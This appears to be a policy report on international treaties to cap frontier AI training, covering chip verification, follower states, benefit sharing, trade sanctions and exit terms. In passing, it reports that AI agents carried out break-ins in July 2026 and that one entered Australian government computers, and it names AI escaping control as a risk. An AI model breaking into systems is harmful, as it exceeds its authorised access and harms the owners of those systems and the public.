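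The spread of hardware adds to the problem. Most AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, but smuggling and sales to small buyers scatter chips more widely. Better distributed training methods would let those chips work together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce hardware limits, leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to break an agreement.

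If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model before governments act, a limit on training comes too late to contain it. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but running the finished model takes only a few. Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because developers make many copies during training and the weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte. The same problem weakens the conditional treaty, because a test might reveal the danger only after the model exists.

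It also affects the MIRI draft's permission to keep using existing models. In August 2025, the draft said these models did not seem capable enough to need close monitoring when in use. But the AI agents behind the July 2026 break-ins needed no further training to carry them out. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, but after them negotiators could no longer assume that every existing model was safe to run.

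Barnett recommends that governments preserve the option of restraint through five steps:

- find out where AI chips are and stop smuggling
- keep chip production in a few countries
- develop reliable ways to monitor chips
- require developers to report capabilities and incidents
- exchange information with other countries, especially between the United States and China

Barnett considers the present costs of these steps relatively small, which may be true for the leading states. But the detailed advice is to restrict direct chip purchases by small buyers, who would rent computing power instead, and to send chip-making equipment only to countries likely to accept later inspections. India, which wants to make its own chips, could see this as a plan to keep it a customer.

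Barnett advises acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument doesn't show how much time is left, so it supports light precautions, such as reporting rules, more strongly than burdensome ones.

### Secrets, power and cheating

Under the MIRI draft, an American company might have to show a Chinese inspector how it trains its models. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, and sensitive military sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits, but an expert inspector could still remember a useful technique. Limiting the speed of links between chips is attractive partly because inspectors could verify it without seeing any code. If rivals trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let each other confirm it, as Barnett suggests for a last resort, but they would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

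Both plans respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold. The head of the MIRI draft's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. The draft's research limits are meant to make such reductions less necessary, but research is much harder to police than large data centres because a few people with common hardware can make an important discovery. The conditional treaty has no research limits, so the institutes would have to revise its threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues' review includes a proposal to do so every couple of months.

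The MIRI draft acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argues that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but it does not justify giving two governments a veto over everyone else's training. The conditional treaty spreads the decisions among national institutes, but those that Scholefield and colleagues list all belong to rich countries or the EU. Their review mentions regional institutes as a way to include other countries.

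A country that cheated openly could move quickly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in about 12 days. The MIRI draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself. One run of that size might not produce superintelligence, so other countries would probably have somewhat longer than 12 days to respond.

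If countries destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal rejects this option on the grounds that the world would lose too many benefits, and instead lets the executive council cap yearly chip production. A cap would reduce the problem Gan identified, that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate, but only if both leading states agreed to impose one.

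### Where follower states come in

Follower states matter to these plans because they host, buy and help make AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, a host such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would declare its data centres, which inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Under the conditional treaty, cloud companies in the host country would identify their customers and report each customer's compute use. Either requirement would make it harder for a developer to go abroad to train a model it could not train at home.

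Some host countries may face similar checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the United States use remote video inspections and live video tours to confirm that exported chips are where they should be, and argues that this would test methods for a later agreement. Malaysia and Brazil, where many chip imports now need an American licence, could be among the first places to try these checks.

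Under the MIRI agreement, member countries would get near-automatic approval to buy chips, while non-members would be refused almost automatically. If India joined, it could keep its shared pool of chips, but it would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100s and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The conditional treaty would require reports of chip sales and purchases but would not cut off countries that stayed out.

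Suppliers, above all TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, have the most leverage. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Both plans would need the cooperation of such companies to control new chips reliably, but the MIRI draft's executive council would not initially include Taiwan or the Netherlands. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI.

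China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so the authors suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The draft's limits on research into better chips would also hurt Taiwan and the Netherlands in a way they would not hurt most hosts and buyers, by restricting the work that keeps TSMC and ASML ahead of their competitors.

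## How proposed agreements would bring in follower states

Every plan for limiting frontier AI requires follower states to do something, such as report who rents their data centres, admit inspectors or promise not to build certain models. Safety alone gives a small state little reason to agree, because its compliance barely changes the risk. Drafters therefore propose to pay follower states, give them a share in a joint laboratory, or cut off their trade if they refuse. How much inducement these states need depends partly on how long the limit lasts.

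### Sharing resources, access or income

Benefit sharing means helping other countries gain from AI faster or more fully than the market alone would allow. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes several motives for it. Development organisations want poorer countries to grow. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Leading states may want customers, allies or signatures on an agreement.

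Sharing the benefits of AI can persuade states to accept limits on its development only if the benefits come with conditions. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad. In an AI version, members would get access to AI in return for promising to develop it safely and keep high-risk models from non-members.

A leading state could share resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training for engineers and knowledge of how companies train their models. Sharing them would suit a country like India that wants its own AI industry, but one resource is often of little use without the others. Chips need electricity and engineers, for example, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

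Access to finished systems suits countries that mainly want to use AI, but it can be expensive. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, as donors do for vaccines.

Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on power lines or clinics if it needs those more than AI. But companies or governments must be willing to give it. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and meant to pass the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it reportedly planned to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments also have a poor record of giving. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN foreign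 aid target of 0.7% of national income.

### The conflict between spreading AI and limiting it

Benefit sharing can undermine the limit it is meant to support. If more people have powerful models, more people can misuse them, and if more developers work near the frontier, competition may push them to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could outweigh the benefits. They suggest offering powerful models only through the developer's servers and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared chips to train a high-risk model.

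These precautions protect the provider but make the offer less reliable for the recipient, because a provider can withdraw access to its servers at any time, as the American ban of June 2026 showed. A state that had given up its own AI programme in return for that access would then have neither the programme nor the access.

| What a leading state shares | Can it take the benefit back? | Could it spread dangerous capability? |
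|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Yes, though the cloud company can check how customers use it |
| Chips | Hardly, after delivery | Yes |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes, at once | To some extent, depending on the safeguards |
| A new open-weight model | No | Yes, and users can remove the safeguards |
| Money | Only future payments | Little, unless the recipient spends it on frontier AI |

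Paying follower states carries the least danger, but a leading state could stop paying. It could make its promise more credible by putting several years' contributions into a fund before the limit took effect.

Sharing income might also weaken the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are more willing to pause if the loser keeps part of the prize. Sharing technology could have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite work suggesting that it can bring a trailing state close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

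Some sharing doesn't involve frontier AI. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, and in September 2026 it launched a coalition of 60 organisations to make AI work better in underrepresented languages. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said the foundation would want this work done "even if AI was frozen right now", although he was not calling for a freeze (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). A training cap would not affect such projects, but a government that gets this help anyway has no reason to accept a limit in return.

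A provider's conditions could also deepen the dependence that many developing countries want to escape, for example by requiring a country to use only the provider's cloud services or not to develop competing models. Politics affects which countries get an offer. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A small country that neither is trying to win over may get little.

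### The Global Fund on AI

The best-known proposal for sharing money is the Global Fund on AI. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in September 2024, according to a later UN report. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and other basic capacity in developing countries. In his speech, published as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The five largest American spenders on AI infrastructure are projected to spend about that much every day and a half in 2026. The target amounts to roughly 50 cents per person in the Global South outside China.

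The UN has looked for ways to raise the money without obliging anyone to pay. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several, including joint financing with development banks. Under another, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate.

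It is not known how much anyone has pledged to the fund. In July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something he had called for. His term ends on 31 December, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026), so his successor will probably have to find most of the money.

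In November 2026 Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety, where participants proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's final appeal was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the South's AI capacity, though Xinhua's report doesn't specify amounts.

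As Guterres describes it, the AI fund would not ask countries to limit their AI, so for now it is a plan for development aid. To win countries' consent to a treaty, it could pay their compliance costs and share control with them, as the ozone agreement's Multilateral Fund does. Its grants are already meant to depend on results, which could include compliance.

Whether $3 billion would be enough depends on what the agreement restricts. In the earlier worked example, a developing state would accept a cap on frontier training alone for a payment of 0.1% of its income. For all of Sub-Saharan Africa, whose economies produce about $2 trillion a year, that is $2 billion a year. If the agreement also restricted chips and open-weight models, the payment would have to exceed 1.75% of income, or $35 billion a year. The example's numbers are invented, but a fund of the proposed size could plausibly pay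 for consent to a cap on frontier training, but not to the broader restrictions.

### Certification backed by trade

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the proposals that use a compute threshold, in this case 10²⁴ FLOP.

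Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips and other inputs. The organisation might also require every certified country to apply both bans. Each country that joined would then close its market to those still outside, much as happened under the Montreal Protocol's trade measures.

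The threat would worry a country that depends on exports. The developing state in the worked example would accept even the wider limits if refusing cost it more than 1.85% of its income in lost trade. India's IT and outsourcing companies earn several times that share of GDP, much of it from foreign clients.

But the same threat is weak against the United States. Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary there, so a strict inspector might refuse to certify the country. Few governments would then stop buying American AI, let alone everything Americans make with it. If the organisation relaxed its standards to avoid that confrontation, it would be holding small countries to rules it could not enforce on the country with the most dangerous models. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so the armed forces of both leading states could carry on as before.

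Enforcement would be expensive for importers as well. The Montreal Protocol covered a short list of chemicals and the products containing them. People now use AI to write software, answer customers and design goods, and a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a shirt whether its designer used an uncertified model.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a narrower measure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It combines an inspection agency with an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency has certified. This would be easier to enforce because customs officers can recognise a chip and very few companies make advanced ones.

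Either version could exclude a poor country such as Fiji because it lacks regulators, even if nobody there is building anything dangerous. The organisation could avoid much of this unfairness by automatically certifying countries that have no data centre large enough for a regulated training run.

### A joint laboratory

Another proposal would give follower states a share in frontier AI itself. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that a single heavily guarded institution develop all of the world's advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block all other training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. The institution would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it failed, it would stop until researchers made new breakthroughs.

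All members would share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first shared results to be scientific discoveries, perhaps new medicines, because passing these on to one more country costs almost nothing. Income from general-purpose systems could follow. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips, chip designs and the machines for making them.

Wide membership would make it harder to keep the laboratory's methods secret. They could not be allowed to leak, because a method that gets the same performance from a smaller, safer model might also make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose letting every country join the moratorium but admitting only vetted researchers to the most advanced work. Even researchers in member countries would see the laboratory's findings only after a security review.

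A follower state would stop its own frontier work in return for a share of research it could not inspect or speed up. If the laboratory never proved its general-purpose models safe, the state would never receive most of the promised income. Countries that could not expect to build such models would lose little by accepting. India would give up much more, and might reasonably ask for seats on the governing body and a fixed share of any income.

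The leading states would have to hand over or close their most valuable laboratories, a far greater sacrifice than any they have made so far. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address the politics of this. Other proposals would require similar sacrifices. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which only a joint laboratory could train models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody could exceed the upper limit.

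*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a more modest institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would work with existing laboratories and local businesses to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers neglect. It is much easier to imagine because leading states could support it without shutting anything down. The Collaborative could provide the benefits that follower states receive in exchange for restraint, but a separate agreement would have to set the limit on AI development.

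### Following the leading states under threat

MIRI's draft agreement depends much more on pressure. The United States and China would agree first, and other countries would have to follow or face sanctions. Finke likewise expects the countries that sign a limit to press others to join, since the danger threatens everyone.

The two leading states would give up little by applying such pressure, and Malaysia's compliance with American chip rules suggests that it often works. It would work less well on a large country that can wait, as India showed by holding out against the nuclear bargain.

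The two leading states would also have to apply the sanctions together. They compete for the support of follower states, so each would be tempted to overlook a violation by a country it wanted as a partner. If China kept selling chips to a country the United States had cut off, that country could stay out of the agreement and China would gain a customer.

Sanctions are also the hardest of these measures to defend as fair. A government would have to obey rules it had no part in drafting, and under the MIRI draft it would initially have no seat on the executive council. The countries under pressure face the danger too, which justifies some insistence, but not denying them a vote on matters such as how long the limit lasts or who may buy chips.

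### Exit terms

A state that would refuse a permanent limit on training compute may accept one that lasts five years. Finke compares ways to end such a limit and recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions" that AI safety research and society's preparations would have to meet before the limit could rise. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social change and AI that escapes control. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

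A member could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to train at the limit, and wants members to have time to stay ahead of it. If no outsider could do that, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Follower states that refuse to join would therefore give the leading states a reason to keep the clause.

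The effect of a time limit on a follower state depends on how soon that state could reach the ceiling. Suppose one country could train a model above the ceiling in three years and another in ten. A five-year ceiling would delay the first by two years, or by four if members extended it to seven, and would not affect the second. A permanent ceiling would prevent both from training such a model.

Temporary limits have a disadvantage for followers. Under an equal ceiling, they could catch up with the leading states' models while the limit lasted. When the ceiling rose, the countries with the most chips would move ahead again. A follower that had closed its programme would need much longer than four months to rebuild it, while a leading state could restart in the data centres it already had.

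Governments may therefore disagree about how long a limit should last. A government that mainly fears dangerous AI, as Belize seems to, might prefer a limit with no end date, while one that hopes to build frontier models would want a short limit and a vote on its renewal. That vote would give it the kind of leverage that states without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995. Finke mentions a variation that would let a chosen group of members approve the next phase for everyone. If the group consisted of the leading states, followers would have no say over when the limit ended.

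None of the treaties Finke reviewed sets a condition for ending once it has achieved its purpose, so there is little experience with such conditions. They could also be abused. For example, if the limit could rise only after a long period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause an incident.

### Would a pact between the two leading states be enough?

The United States and China could avoid most of this bargaining by making an agreement with only each other. Since they build nearly all the frontier models, a limit on the two would cover almost all the work that needs limiting now. Two governments can also settle terms much faster than 193. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI produced no limit, while the United States and China arranged an incident channel within a few months of starting talks.

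Proposed agreements could add other countries later. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes three parallel efforts: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal on incidents, and UN processes open to all countries. It suggests the UN could eventually bring these efforts together. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, waiting for every country's consent could be a greater mistake than starting without it.

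The main argument against a two-state pact is that a third country could soon pass the limit. India's shared pool contains about 38,000 chips. If they were all as fast as Nvidia's H100 and could work together, they could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours, and a ceiling a hundred times higher in about a month. Many projects share the pool, but a government could buy a single cluster of that size. A pact with a low ceiling therefore needs to include follower states from the beginning.

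A high ceiling would allow more time, since a third country would need more chips to pass it. But even then the leading states would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to help control the supply of chips, and host countries to report who was renting them. Without that help, an American or Chinese company could move a forbidden training run abroad. Each leading state would also worry that an outsider was catching up, and Finke expects members to want to leave in that situation.

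A pact between two states would also serve mainly those two. The incident channel Washington proposed in September was to cover AI incidents with national security implications, Cyprus Mail reported. Neither government has promised to warn a third country if an AI agent enters that country's government computers, as one did in Australia. The two could also write rules that protected their lead as well as everyone's safety, and other states would struggle to tell which purpose a rule served.

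A two-state pact could probably work for a few years if the ceiling were high and chip suppliers cooperated, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent limit. The leading states would do better to use those years to offer other countries money, a vote on renewal and an equal ceiling, before a third country had enough chips to demand them.
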